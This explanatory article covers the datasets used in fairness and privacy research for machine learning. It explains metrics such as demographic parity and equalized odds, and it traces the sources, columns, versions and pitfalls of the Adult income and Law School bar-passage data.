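# Benchmark Datasets for Fair and Private Learning: Adult, Law School, Bank Marketing, Credit Default and UTKFace

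## Why do studies of fair and private learning keep using the same few datasets?

Machine learning fits a computer program to past examples so that the program can make predictions about new cases. Banks use it to estimate who will repay a loan, and employers use it to sort job applications. Two research fields study how these programs affect people. Fair learning, also known as algorithmic fairness, measures whether a program treats some groups worse than others and looks for ways to reduce the difference. Private learning looks for training methods that keep a program from revealing facts about the people whose records it was trained on.

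Researchers in both fields test their methods on the same few public datasets. Five common ones are Adult (US census incomes), Law School (US law students), Bank Marketing (calls made by a Portuguese bank), Credit Default (Taiwanese credit card clients) and UTKFace (labelled photographs of faces). Researchers reuse them largely because of what a fairness test has to measure.

### Twenty people and one classifier

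A classifier is a program that assigns each case to a class. Most fairness research uses two classes and treats one as positive, such as "will repay the loan". To train a classifier, a researcher supplies a table with one row per person. Most columns hold features, such as age or occupation, that the program uses to make its prediction. One column holds the outcome, the true answer that the program learns to predict.

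Suppose a researcher trains a classifier to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year and tests it on twenty new people, ten men and ten women.

| | Predicted above $50,000 | Predicted $50,000 or less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who earn above $50,000 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Men who earn $50,000 or less | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Women who earn above $50,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Women who earn $50,000 or less | 0 | 8 | 8 |

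Sex is the sensitive attribute here, meaning a recorded characteristic that the researcher uses to split people into groups and check for unequal treatment. The base rate of a group is the share of its members who truly have the positive outcome, which is 5 of 10 for the men and 2 of 10 for the women. The classifier is right about 16 of the 20 people, an accuracy of 80%, but a constant predictor, which gives everyone the more common answer, would already be right about 13 of them, or 65%.

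The demographic parity difference compares how often each group receives the positive prediction, whatever the truth about its members. Writing Ŷ for the prediction and Y for the true outcome, with 1 for "above $50,000":

P(Ŷ = 1 | men) − P(Ŷ = 1 | women) = 6/10 − 1/10 = 0.5

The equal opportunity difference looks only at people who really are positive and asks what share of them the classifier finds. This share is the true positive rate:

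P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, men) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, women) = 4/5 − 1/2 = 0.3

Equalized odds also compares the false positive rate, which is the share of truly negative people whom the classifier wrongly predicts to be positive. Here the rate is 2/5 for the men and 0/8 for the women, a gap of 0.4. A classifier satisfies equalized odds when both gaps are zero.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced both of these criteria and criticized demographic parity for two reasons. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by accepting the qualified applicants of one group and random applicants of another, as long as the acceptance rates matched. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect classifier whenever base rates differ. Among the twenty people, 0.5 of the men and 0.2 of the women earn above the line, so a program that made no mistakes would have a demographic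 parity difference of 0.3, while both of its equalized odds gaps would be zero.

Pessach and Shmueli (2020) pointed out in a survey of the field that equalized odds treats the outcome column as the truth and assumes that its base rates did not result from biased treatment. If unequal pay kept some of the eight women below $50,000, a classifier that reproduced the pay record exactly would still pass the test. A fairness score can therefore be no more reliable than the outcome column, which comes with the dataset.

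### One name, four numbers

Equalized odds consists of two gaps, but papers usually report one figure, and they compute it in different ways. Fairlearn, an open-source Python library for measuring fairness, returns the larger gap by default, which is 0.4 for the twenty people, and offers the mean, 0.35, as an option. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) adds the gaps together, which gives 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 2. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) prints a formula for "equalized odds difference" that contains only the true positive rate gap, 0.3, which most other researchers would call the equal opportunity difference.

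The same classifier, tested on the same people, can have an "equalized odds difference" of 0.3, 0.35, 0.4 or 0.7, depending on how a paper defines the term. A score of 0.4 in one paper and 0.7 in another may therefore describe identical results.

By contrast, demographic parity is one idea with many names. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* lists independence, group fairness, statistical parity and disparate impact as other names for it. Pessach and Shmueli use "disparate impact" only for the ratio of the two positive prediction rates, which for the twenty people is 0.1 divided by 0.6, or about 0.17. US discrimination law has a rule of thumb that this ratio should be at least 0.8. Le Quy and colleagues keep the sign of the difference between the rates, so a negative value means the group usually at a disadvantage had the higher rate.

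### What differential privacy promises

Private learning has a more settled definition. Differential privacy is a guarantee that adding or removing one person's record barely changes what a training procedure outputs. In its usual form it fits on one line:

Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ

M is the training procedure, which must be random, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. D and D′ are any two datasets that differ only in that one contains an extra person. T is any set of possible results. The inequality must hold for every such pair, in both directions, and for every T.

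Epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result. The record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 times at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 times at ε = 8. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance, which researchers normally set well below one divided by the number of records. The most common way to train under this guarantee is DP-SGD, which limits each record's influence on the model and adds random noise.

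The guarantee covers the two high-earning women in the invented table as much as anyone else. Removing one of them takes away half the data on high-earning women, but training must still produce almost the same model. This is why many people who study privacy also study fairness, and need data suited to both.

### What a usable dataset has to contain

Hardt and colleagues call their criteria "oblivious" because checking them requires only three facts about each person: the prediction, the true outcome and the group. Every fairness figure above comes from the eight counts in the inner cells of the table of twenty people. The researcher's own classifier supplies the prediction, so the dataset has to supply the true outcome and the group.

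Leaving the sensitive attribute out does not help. A classifier trained without data on people's sex can often infer it from other columns, which Hardt and colleagues call redundant encodings, and no one can check whether it has done so without the sex column.

An experiment on privacy alone could use almost any dataset with one row per person. A fairness experiment needs row-level records that anyone may download, with a real outcome and at least one sensitive attribute, and few datasets qualify. When Simson and colleagues assembled FairGround, a library of tabular datasets for fairness research, they started from the datasets in an earlier survey and dropped eleven because the data were not public or had restricted access. They dropped eighteen more because they could not recreate the data or because the data did not fit the pattern of features, outcome and sensitive attribute. A well-known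 dataset on US credit scores covers 301,536 people, but the public version gives only totals for each score and racial group. Another dataset, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, covers thousands of patients, but the files available to researchers lack their demographic details.

Suitable datasets are scarce partly because of legal limits on sensitive data. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 142 papers and the 36 tabular datasets used in them. None of the datasets recorded religion or political opinion, and three recorded disability or health. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data on religion and health, and the Americans with Disabilities Act limits what employers may ask. These laws protect people from misuse of such information, but they also make it hard to check whether a program discriminates based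 on it.

But the law cannot be the whole explanation. The same 36 datasets contain more information on wealth and social class than the papers use. Fairness researchers usually treat income as the thing to predict, and few think of it as a characteristic that might need protecting, apparently more out of habit than because of the law.

### How the habit formed

Adult was already available when fairness research began. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, an online archive started in 1987, gave researchers ready-made datasets with a fixed split into training and test records. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated Adult to the archive in 1996 as a general test for prediction methods, not for fairness, but it included sex, race and age.

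The earliest fairness paper on Adult that Ding, Hardt and colleagues found for *Retiring Adult* (2021) is *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), by Calders and colleagues. They wanted an accurate classifier whose predictions were independent of a given binary attribute, meaning a demographic parity difference of zero. According to Ding and colleagues, Calders and colleagues chose Adult partly because it had such an attribute. An earlier paper by Pedreschi and colleagues used the much smaller German Credit dataset, which never became as popular.

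In 2013 Zemel and colleagues proposed learning fair representations, a method that first re-encodes each person's record to reveal as little as possible about group membership while keeping as much of the other information as possible. The method became a standard baseline. Zemel and colleagues had tested it on Adult, among other datasets, so researchers claiming an improvement had good reason to use the same data. Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, another widely used toolkit, also made Adult easy to choose by offering it as one of a few standard examples. Ding and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers that had used Adult by 2021.

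In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) give the fullest count for the whole field. They reviewed 558 articles on fairness from seven major conferences and a number of workshops between 2014 and June 2021, and recorded every dataset that researchers trained on, tested on or audited. Of the 226 datasets they found, more than a hundred appeared in only one article, in some cases because the data were not public, and just nine appeared in ten or more.

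| Dataset | What it holds | Articles using it |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | US census incomes | 118 |
| COMPAS | Risk scores of Florida defendants | 81 |
| German Credit | Loans made by a German bank in the 1970s | 35 |
| Communities and Crime | Violent crime rates in US communities | 26 |
| Bank Marketing | Calls made by a Portuguese bank | 19 |
| Law School | US law students | 17 |
| CelebA | Photographs of celebrities | 16 |
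| MovieLens | Film ratings | 14 |
| Credit Default | Taiwanese credit card clients | 11 |

Adult appears in about one article in five. The figure of 118 is lower than the count by Ding and colleagues, who used Google Scholar, because Fabris and colleagues counted only articles from particular venues with words such as "fair" or "bias" in the title. UTKFace, one of more than ten face datasets in the survey, is not in the top nine. It is included because its photographs are labelled with age, gender and ethnicity.

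Fabris and colleagues think the leading datasets became standard through a few early and influential papers, which gave later researchers a clear incentive to test new ideas on the same data. They think this makes some sense because the data come from real human processes, contain sensitive attributes and show different base rates across groups. Using them also signals that the data were not "made up to fit the algorithm". That is a fair point, since a researcher who can choose any dataset could pick one that favors their method.

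Still, a shared test is only useful if it can tell good methods from bad ones, and FairGround gives reason to doubt that the usual datasets can. Simson and colleagues ran seven fairness methods on 44 datasets. On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, three of the seven never came first on either of the two fairness measures. Across all 44, each method came first on at least one dataset when measured by equalized odds difference. A researcher who used only the usual three would have had reason to discard methods that were the best choice for other data.

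Researchers reuse the same datasets partly because they don't know about others. Fabris and colleagues mention BUPT Faces, a face dataset whose creators introduced it as only the second with race labels, although several already existed, including UTKFace. Surveys can further limit which datasets researchers learn about. Le Quy and colleagues, for example, included only public datasets that at least three fairness papers had already used, which is a sensible way to keep a survey manageable but leaves out new datasets.

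Four of the five datasets below directly meet the requirements for a fairness test. UTKFace has no outcome in the ordinary sense, so researchers predict one of its labels, such as gender, instead.

| Dataset | What a row is | Outcome | Country | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | A person who answered a census survey | Income above $50,000 | United States | 1994 |
| Law School | A law student | Passes the bar exam | United States | 1991 |
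| Bank Marketing | A client whom the bank telephoned | Subscribes to a deposit | Portugal | 2008–2013 |
| Credit Default | A credit card client | Defaults on a payment | Taiwan | 2005 |
| UTKFace | A photograph of a face | None; researchers pick a label | None given | 2017 (release) |

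## What is in the Adult income data, and why does its $50,000 line matter?

Adult has 48,842 rows, each describing a person who took part in a US government survey in March 1994. A classifier has to predict whether that person's income was above $50,000. Researchers still test on Adult. For example, *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026), which proposes a way to measure and explain unfairness, uses it to illustrate its results. For 25 years, the dataset's documentation did not make clear which survey the rows came from.

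### Tracing the rows to a survey

The description that accompanies the data gives the source only as the 1994 Census database, which could mean any of several large collections that the US Census Bureau publishes. According to that description, as reproduced on YData's profile page *Dataset statistics*, Barry Becker kept people who were over 16, worked at least some hours each week, had an adjusted gross income above $100 and had a survey weight above 1. Adjusted gross income is the total income on a US tax return minus certain deductions. These rules leave out children, people without work and people with almost no income, so a base rate in Adult describes working adults, not the whole country.

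In 2021, Ding and colleagues identified the survey behind Adult as the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households that the government uses for its official unemployment figures. Their clue was the documentation of KDD Census-Income, a larger sister dataset that Ronny Kohavi also helped create. Once a year the survey has a supplement with extra questions, and they used the 1994 supplement as their starting point.

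The supplement has more than 400 variables that might correspond to a column in Adult, and Adult's documentation doesn't name any of them. Ding and colleagues therefore rebuilt the file one column at a time. They searched for candidate variables by keyword, used the survey's manual to translate each candidate's codes into Adult's codes, and then searched the partly rebuilt data for the nearest match to each Adult row. They accepted a candidate only if every row had an exact match on that column and all the columns before it. Each added column makes an exact match harder, so a wrong variable is unlikely to pass by luck.

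Thirteen of the fifteen columns, counting the outcome, matched exactly. In the native country column, most rows matched, and the rest did after Ding and colleagues changed Russia and Guyana, which Adult's documentation does not list, to "unknown". The survey weight had no exact match. When they applied Becker's rules as far as they could, they got 49,531 rows, 689 more than Adult has. They think the extra rows remain because they could not apply the rule about weights.

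The rebuilt file, called IPUMS Adult after the service that supplied the survey data, gives each person's income in dollars, whereas Adult records only whether it was above or below $50,000. Researchers can therefore use a different threshold.

Knowing the source also helps in judging the data's quality. Fabris and colleagues note that trained, paid interviewers collected the answers from people who had agreed to take part, and that the Census Bureau designed the original sample to represent the US population. But people tend to under-report their income in household surveys, and the category "Asian Pacific Islander" is out of date.

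The UCI archive also offers the Adult data as *Census Income* (Kohavi, 1996), so papers on "Adult" and on "Census Income" may use the same rows. KDD Census-Income is a different file with 299,285 rows.

### The columns

Le Quy and colleagues list the fourteen features as follows.

| Column | What it records | Values | Missing entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| age | Age in years | 17 to 90 | 0 |
| workclass | Type of employer | 7 categories | 2,799 |
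| fnlwgt | Survey weight | 13,492 to 1,490,400 | 0 |
| education | Highest level of education | 16 categories | 0 |
| education-num | The same level as a number | 1 to 16 | 0 |
| marital-status | Marital status | 7 categories | 0 |
| occupation | Kind of job | 14 categories | 2,809 |
| relationship | Role in the household, such as husband | 6 categories | 0 |
| race | Race | 5 categories | 0 |
| sex | Sex | 2 categories | 0 |
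| capital-gain | Capital gains in dollars | 0 to 99,999 | 0 |
| capital-loss | Capital losses in dollars | 0 to 4,356 | 0 |
| hours-per-week | Weekly working hours | 1 to 99 | 0 |
| native-country | Country of origin | 41 categories | 857 |

The column fnlwgt, short for "final weight", does not describe the person. The Census Bureau calculates weights so that analysts can make a sample match the national population, with some people counting for more than others. Fabris and colleagues call the column's precise meaning unclear. The weights cannot be simple head counts, because even if every row had the smallest weight in the file, they would add up to about 600 million, more than twice the US population in 1994. A classifier trained with this column learns partly from the design of the survey. Le Quy and colleagues drop it, as several earlier papers did.

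The education number is easy to misread too. It is a rank on a scale of sixteen levels and repeats what the education column already records. *Shapley meets Rawls* describes it as years of education, but a sample row in *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024), a study of AI explainability, lists the number 7 for a person who left school in 11th grade. A bachelor's degree has the number 13.

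The Census Bureau capped capital gains in the data at $99,999 to keep very wealthy people from being recognized. A recorded gain of $99,999 means that amount or more.

Three columns are incomplete, with 6,465 missing values in 3,620 rows, or 7.4% of the file. At least 1,988 people must lack both an employer type and an occupation, since 3,620 rows could not otherwise contain so many missing values. Many researchers delete all 3,620 rows, which leaves 45,222. Others keep the whole file, and some do not say what they did. Missing values can also be kept by accident. In *uci adult income*, a copy on the Hugging Face website, occupation has fifteen values instead of fourteen, which suggests that missing entries were counted as an occupation.

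A third version contains only the training part of the archive's fixed split. *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (2021), which proposes a fairness adjustment for classifiers, uses this version. The row count is often the quickest way to tell which version a paper used, since the full file has 48,842 rows, the cleaned one has 45,222 and the training part has 32,561.

### Group sizes and base rates

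Published figures for Adult's groups come from different versions of the file, sometimes within one paper. Le Quy and colleagues count men and women in the full file but count race and age groups in the cleaned one. The shares by race come from *FairTest* (2015), which introduced a tool for finding unwarranted associations in data. Its table on race covers exactly half of the full file. The two narrower age bands come from *Fairness Interventions in Classification*, which does not state which version of the file it used.

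| Group | Rows | Share above $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 32,650 (full file) | 30% (full file) |
| Women | 16,192 (full file) | 11% (full file) |
| White | 38,903 (cleaned file) | 25% (half of full file) |
| Non-white | 6,319 (cleaned file) | – |
| Black | – | 12% (half of full file) |
| Asian | – | 27% (half of full file) |
| Aged 25 to 60 | 35,066 (cleaned file) | – |
| Under 25 or over 60 | 10,156 (cleaned file) | – |
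| Under 29 | 11,295 (version not stated) | 4% (version not stated) |
| Aged 29 to 37 | 9,914 (version not stated) | 24% (version not stated) |

The figures for sex are the most reliable. *FAHT* (2019), a paper on fair decision trees for streaming data, reports a gap of 19.45 percentage points between the shares of men and women above the $50,000 line. The training part alone is similar, with 1,179 of its 10,771 women (10.9%) above the line.

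Together these numbers imply that about 11,700 people in the full file, just under 24%, have incomes above $50,000. For the cleaned file, Le Quy and colleagues give a ratio of 1 person above the line to 3.03 below it, so 24.8%, or about 11,220 people, are above. Only about 480 of the 3,620 deleted people, or 13%, were therefore above the line. Cleaning the file removes mostly people with lower incomes, so papers that use the cleaned file have a slightly different population from those that use the full one.

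Le Quy and colleagues follow earlier papers in splitting race into white and non-white. This puts Asian people, who have the highest base rate in the table for race, in the same group as Black people, who have the lowest. The gap between white and Black people is 13 points, but the gap between white and non-white people is smaller because the non-white group includes Asian people. A method could therefore do well on the binary comparison and still treat Black people badly.

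Age has a similar problem. Le Quy and colleagues compare people aged 25 to 60 with everyone younger or older, so a 19-year-old and a 70-year-old belong to the same group. Few of the youngest or oldest people have high incomes, presumably for different reasons.

Averages can also hide differences within groups. *FairTest* searched for the subgroups in which women were at the greatest disadvantage compared with men. It found them among older people with 9 to 11 "years" of education, which are probably levels on the sixteen-level scale, and among people with more education than that. *FairTest* describes the second result as surprising. The 19-point average gap therefore understates the difference among some well-educated people.

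### Why deleting the sex column does not hide sex

Two of the six values in the relationship column are "Husband" and "Wife", so a classifier without access to the sex column can still identify husbands as men and wives as women. This is the clearest case in Adult of what Hardt and colleagues call redundant encodings.

Marital status is a weaker clue to sex because it does not separate husbands from wives, but it still differs between men and women. In a sample of 3,000 rows that *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) used to demonstrate a tool for finding bias, most of the men were married and most of the women were single. Working hours also differ by sex. Le Quy and colleagues found about seven times as many men as women working more than 40 hours a week. The data has only twice as many men as women, so a man is roughly three and a half times as likely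 to work those hours. *Shapley meets Rawls* trains its classifier on age, education, weekly hours and marital status, with gender as the sensitive attribute, so two of its four features are strongly linked to the sensitive one.

A researcher could delete every column that reveals a person's sex, but these columns also help to predict income. *Capuchin* (2019) repairs the training data instead of changing the classifier. In its test on Adult, it labelled marital status "inadmissible", meaning that the column should not influence the prediction, while hours, occupation, age and education could. Repairing the data improved fairness about as much as deleting sex and marital status, with much higher accuracy.

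### Whose income does the outcome record?

*Capuchin* also makes a more serious claim, that the income column reports household income for married people. If so, a married woman with a small salary could be above the line because of what her husband earns.

The claim goes back at least to *Bias in OLAP Queries* (2018), a database paper that introduced HypDB, a program for checking whether a simple comparison of group averages is misleading. The paper worded the claim more carefully, saying that the income figure, which is adjusted gross income from a tax form, "could be household income" because couples can file one return together.

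Documentation from the data's creators supports the first half of this claim. According to the description of KDD Census-Income, which OpenML reproduces, that dataset's outcome comes from "total person income" and Adult's from "adjusted gross income". Becker's rule about incomes above $100 also uses the tax figure. The second half is an inference from how tax returns work. *Bias in OLAP Queries* argues from the definition of the field and does not trace individual couples. Ding and colleagues instead treat the figure as individual income.

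Some patterns in the data fit the household reading. HypDB found that 30% of men and 11% of women are above the line, but the gap fell from 19 points to about two after it adjusted for attributes such as marital status, education and occupation. Marital status accounted for 58% of the original difference and education for 13%. If the file recorded a couple's joint income for either spouse, married men and married women would be above the line about equally often, and most of the overall gap would come from the larger number of married men. These results do not prove the household reading, because husbands and wives in the file could also be alike in other ways.

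A household survey should include about as many wives as husbands, but Adult has more married men than married women. Becker's rules probably removed some of the wives. The rule about working hours drops women without paid work. The rule about income could drop many more. If the survey recorded a joint tax return under only one spouse, the other would have no recorded income and be excluded. KDD Census-Income, which includes children and people who did not work, has slightly more women than men, 52% to 48% after cleaning. The two-to-one ratio of men to women in Adult therefore probably comes largely from how Becker selected the rows.

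The sister file also shows how much the gap depends on such choices. It uses the same $50,000 line, but *FAHT* reports a gap between men and women of only 7.63 points in it, compared with 19.45 in Adult. This is partly because only about one person in sixteen in the sister file is above the line.

*Bias in OLAP Queries* concludes that nobody should use Adult to investigate gender discrimination. That is sound advice for anyone studying pay in 1994. The problem matters less when a researcher only compares how well two methods equalize predictions on a fixed set of labels, because both are tested on the same labels. Even then, the researcher can't describe the result as a fairer prediction of what women earn.

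### What the $50,000 line does to accuracy

The median income in 1994 was $26,000, so the $50,000 line was almost twice the median. Ding and colleagues found that it fell at the 76th percentile for everyone, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. The base rate for each group is the share of people above the line, which for women was 11%.

Ding and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. It was more accurate for Black people and for women than for people overall, which is unusual because classifiers often do worse on disadvantaged groups. This happens because a constant predictor, which here would put everyone below the $50,000 line, has an accuracy in each group equal to the line's percentile in that group's incomes.

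| Group | Constant predictor | Logistic regression | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76% | 85% | 9 points |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% | 3.4 points |
| Women | 89% | 92.7% | 3.7 points |

A constant predictor would achieve most of the logistic regression's high accuracy for women. The figures in the table imply that the regression was right for about 81% of men, 11 points better than the 70% a constant predictor would get. The model learned far more about which men had high incomes than about which women did, but anyone who looked only at accuracy would have thought it served women better.

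Ding and colleagues also trained a gradient boosted model, which combines many small decision trees, on their reconstruction. It reached 86.4% accuracy, but it found 58.0% of the white people with high incomes and only 46.5% of the Black people with high incomes. This gap of 11.5 points between the true positive rates is an equal opportunity difference, and high accuracy among the many Black people below the line does not reduce it.

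### Moving the line

Ding and colleagues then used the dollar amounts in their reconstruction to create a series of datasets with the same people and features but different income thresholds, from $6,000 to about $70,000 ($72,000 according to their appendix). At each threshold they trained a boosted model and measured its accuracy, demographic parity difference and equal opportunity difference. All three changed substantially with the threshold.

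If the income line is low enough, almost everyone is above it, and if it is high enough, almost nobody is. In both cases the gap in base rates between men and women is close to zero, and in between it has to rise and fall. Even a model that made no mistakes would therefore look more or less fair by demographic parity depending on where the line was drawn.

They then applied three fairness methods at each position, aiming for demographic parity. Zemel and colleagues' method, learning fair representations, works before training. Agarwal and colleagues' method works during training, repeatedly refitting the classifier with adjusted weights until the groups receive similar predictions. Hardt and colleagues' method adjusts the trained model's decisions separately for each group, without changing the model itself.

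The methods had to give up much more accuracy to reach demographic parity when the income line was near $25,000 than when it was near $50,000. A likely reason is that $25,000 is close to the median, so a model gives a positive prediction to a large share of people and may have to change many correct predictions to even out the groups. At $50,000 it gives few people a positive prediction, and changing a small number of predictions is enough. Tests run only at $50,000 would therefore understate how much accuracy the methods can lose at other lines.

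The conflict between different measures of fairness also changed with the line. When the method of Agarwal and colleagues enforced demographic parity, the equal opportunity difference grew steadily as the line rose. In Adult, 30% of men and 11% of women are above $50,000. Suppose a model must give a positive prediction to 20% of each group. It can identify at most 20 of every 30 men above the line, or two thirds, but it could identify all of the women above it. The two true positive rates could then differ by 33 points even though the model satisfies demographic parity exactly. With a low line, the base rates are nearly equal and the conflict almost disappears.

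At the top of the range, the results for equal opportunity became too uncertain for Ding and colleagues to compare the methods meaningfully. The true positive rate uses only people above the line, and there are fewer of them each time the line goes up. The test set had 13,755 people. If a third were women, as in Adult, only about 500 women were above $50,000, and fewer were above $70,000. The 95% confidence intervals, which show how far a result might be off because of sampling error, therefore widened. When Ding and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal opportunity as the goal, they got very similar results. They left out learning fair representations because it does not aim at that measure.

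Some of the losses that Ding and colleagues found at other thresholds may come from settings that no longer suited the task. They tuned the settings for learning fair representations at $50,000, then used them at every other threshold. They had also tuned the boosted model at $50,000. This matters less for the method of Agarwal and colleagues, which ran with its default settings. The row counts are also slightly off. The training and test sets add up to 45,849 people, but the reconstruction has 49,531. The other 3,682 may be rows with missing values, since Adult has a similar number of these (3,620).

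Neither problem undermines the main finding, and Ding and colleagues later offered new prediction tasks from a larger census survey as a replacement for Adult. Other researchers have kept the 1994 data and moved the line. In *FETA*, Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi (2022) set it at $30,000 in the reconstruction, because Ding and colleagues had found the most severe unfairness near there. They tested a different kind of fairness, which requires a prediction to stay the same when only a person's sensitive attributes change. Their neural network failed this test for 89% of people. Retraining it on the failures cut that to 15%, while accuracy fell from 81.6% to 80.0%.

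The 89% is less alarming than it sounds, because the test failed for a person if any one of more than 200,000 combinations of age, marital status, race, native country and sex changed the prediction. Mohammadi and colleagues treated these five attributes as sensitive and, to save computing time, tested only 1% of the test data, about 100 people in each of five runs.

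## What is in the Law School data, and which version do papers use?

In its most common version, Law School has 20,798 rows, each describing a student who entered a US law school in 1991. Classifiers usually predict whether the student passed the bar exam, which law graduates must pass to practice. Unlike Adult, the dataset has a well-documented source, *LSAC National Longitudinal Bar Passage Study* (Wightman, 1998), a report for the Law School Admission Council, the nonprofit that runs the LSAT entrance test. But papers use versions of the data that differ in which students they include and what counts as a "pass".

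### Why the Council wanted the numbers

In the late 1960s, US law schools that had taught almost only white students began special admission programs for minority students. By the late 1980s, critics argued that most of these students dropped out or failed the bar exam. The critics relied on anecdotes, and supporters had no national figures to answer them because most state examining boards would not release results. The Law School Admission Council's Minority Affairs Committee proposed a national study in 1988, and the Council agreed in 1989 to pay for it.

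Linda Wightman, then the Council's vice president for test development and research, led the work. Of the 172 law schools invited, 163 took part. About 40,000 students started law school that fall, and 27,478 of them filled in a questionnaire about their background and agreed to let their schools and the examining boards release their results. By the end of the study, 24,814 had graduated, and Wightman had bar results for 23,103. The study followed graduates until they passed the bar exam or had five chances to take it, about two years after graduation.

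Fourteen states did not cooperate, so Wightman relied on law schools and published lists of people who had passed for data on their graduates. These lists omit failures, so a student who failed once and then passed could look like a first-time success. Wightman estimated that this could have happened to at most 64 students.

| Group | Took the exam | Passed at first attempt | Passed eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
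| White | 19,285 | 91.9% | 96.7% |
| Black | 1,368 | 61.4% | 77.6% |
| Asian American | 961 | 80.7% | 91.9% |
| Other Hispanic | 520 | 74.8% | 89.0% |
| Mexican American | 398 | 75.9% | 88.4% |
| Puerto Rican | 128 | 69.5% | 79.7% |
| American Indian | 107 | 66.4% | 82.2% |
| Other | 319 | 83.1% | 91.5% |
| Everyone | 23,086 | 88.6% | 94.8% |

The total leaves out 17 people whose ethnic group was unknown. Men and women differed by less than two percentage points at the first attempt.

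These results contradicted the critics' claim that most minority students never became lawyers. Supporters of the admission programs had pushed for the study, and the Council itself published it, but the pass rates are simple counts that leave little room for interpretation. Fairness researchers find the data useful because the pass rates at the first attempt differ by more than 30 percentage points between white and Black students.

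### The common file

Le Quy and colleagues list the twelve columns of the 20,798-row file, none of which has missing values. The last column of the table below shows when a law school could first know each value.

| Column | What it records | Values | First known |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsat | LSAT score | 11 to 48 | Application |
| ugpa | Undergraduate grade average | 1.5 to 4.0 | Application |
| race | Race | 6 categories | Application |
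| male | Sex | 2 categories | Application |
| fam_inc | Family income bracket | 5 categories | Application |
| tier | Tier of the law school | 6 categories | Enrollment |
| fulltime | Full-time or part-time | 2 categories | Enrollment |
| zfygpa | First-year law school grades | −3.35 to 3.48 | End of first year |
| decile1b | Class rank in first year, in tenths | 1 to 10 | End of first year |
| decile3 | Class rank in third year, in tenths | 1 to 10 | End of third year |
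| zgpa | Grades over the whole of law school | −6.44 to 4.01 | Graduation |
| pass_bar | Passed the bar exam at the first attempt | 2 categories | After graduation |

The LSAT scores are on a 10-to-48 scale that the Council stopped using in 1991. Le Quy and colleagues describe the full-time column as work status, but *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (2022) describes it as study status, which seems more likely in a survey of students.

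The tier column may also reveal race. Wightman sorted law schools into six groups using seven measures, including the share of minority students. If the six tiers are these groups, a classifier can learn something about a student's race from the tier alone. In Wightman's lowest group, about 40% of the students who took the bar exam were Black, compared with 6% overall.

The file has 17,491 white and 3,307 non-white students, and 11,675 of the students (56.1%) are men. Le Quy and colleagues found that 92.1% of the white students and 72.3% of the non-white students passed. Predicting that everyone passes is therefore about 89% accurate. Unlike in Adult, the positive outcome is the common one, and the few students who fail are harder to identify.

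### The second task: first-year grades

Researchers also use the data to predict students' average grades in the first year of law school. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) did this to illustrate the idea in its title, that a prediction about a person should be the same as it would have been if their race or sex were different. Testing this requires an assumption about how race and sex affect the other columns. One of the paper's models treats LSAT scores and grades as the sum of a part that depends on race and sex and a part that does not. It predicts first-year grades from the second part alone, which makes the predictions slightly less accurate.

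*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) still uses this task, comparing only Black and white students. Its method had almost the same typical prediction error as a rival method (1.054 versus 1.052) and a much lower unfairness score (0.009 versus 0.088). But both errors look large. Wightman rescaled each law school's final grades to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the first-year grades are on a similar scale, always predicting the average would give an error of about 1, and neither method would do better.

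### Which students, and which kind of pass?

The pass_bar column records whether a student passed the bar exam at the first attempt, although its name could also mean passing eventually. Le Quy and colleagues describe it as the first attempt, and Wightman's counts support them. In Wightman's table, the pass rate for everyone who is not white is 71.9% at the first attempt and 85.3% eventually. The corresponding rate in the file is 72.3%, which clearly matches the first-attempt rate better.

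Other papers use the second kind. *Privilege Scores* (2025) uses a version with 22,407 rows that records whether each student ultimately passed. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) predicts whether a student "eventually passed", using data that record success at the first or second attempt. According to Wightman's figures, 374 people passed only at the third attempt or later. If the label stops at the second attempt, these people make up almost a quarter of those counted as failures.

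The number of rows is an imperfect clue to which version a paper uses. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) uses a version with 18,692 rows but links to the same online folder as Le Quy and colleagues. Three papers on first-year grades use data with 21,790, 21,791 and 21,792 rows, probably the same file counted in slightly different ways. They are *Counterfactual Fairness*, *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) and *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking* (2018). The last uses a 10% sample to rank students by their grades.

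| Rows | Outcome | Racial groups | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 23,000 | Passed eventually | Black, Hispanic, white | *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* |
| 22,407 | Passed eventually | Black, non-Black | *Privilege Scores* |
| 22,407 | Law school grades | White, Black, Asian, other | *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* |
| 21,791 | First-year grades | Eight categories | *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* |
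| 20,798 | Passed at first attempt | White, non-white | Le Quy and colleagues |
| 18,692 | Passed at first attempt | – | *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* |

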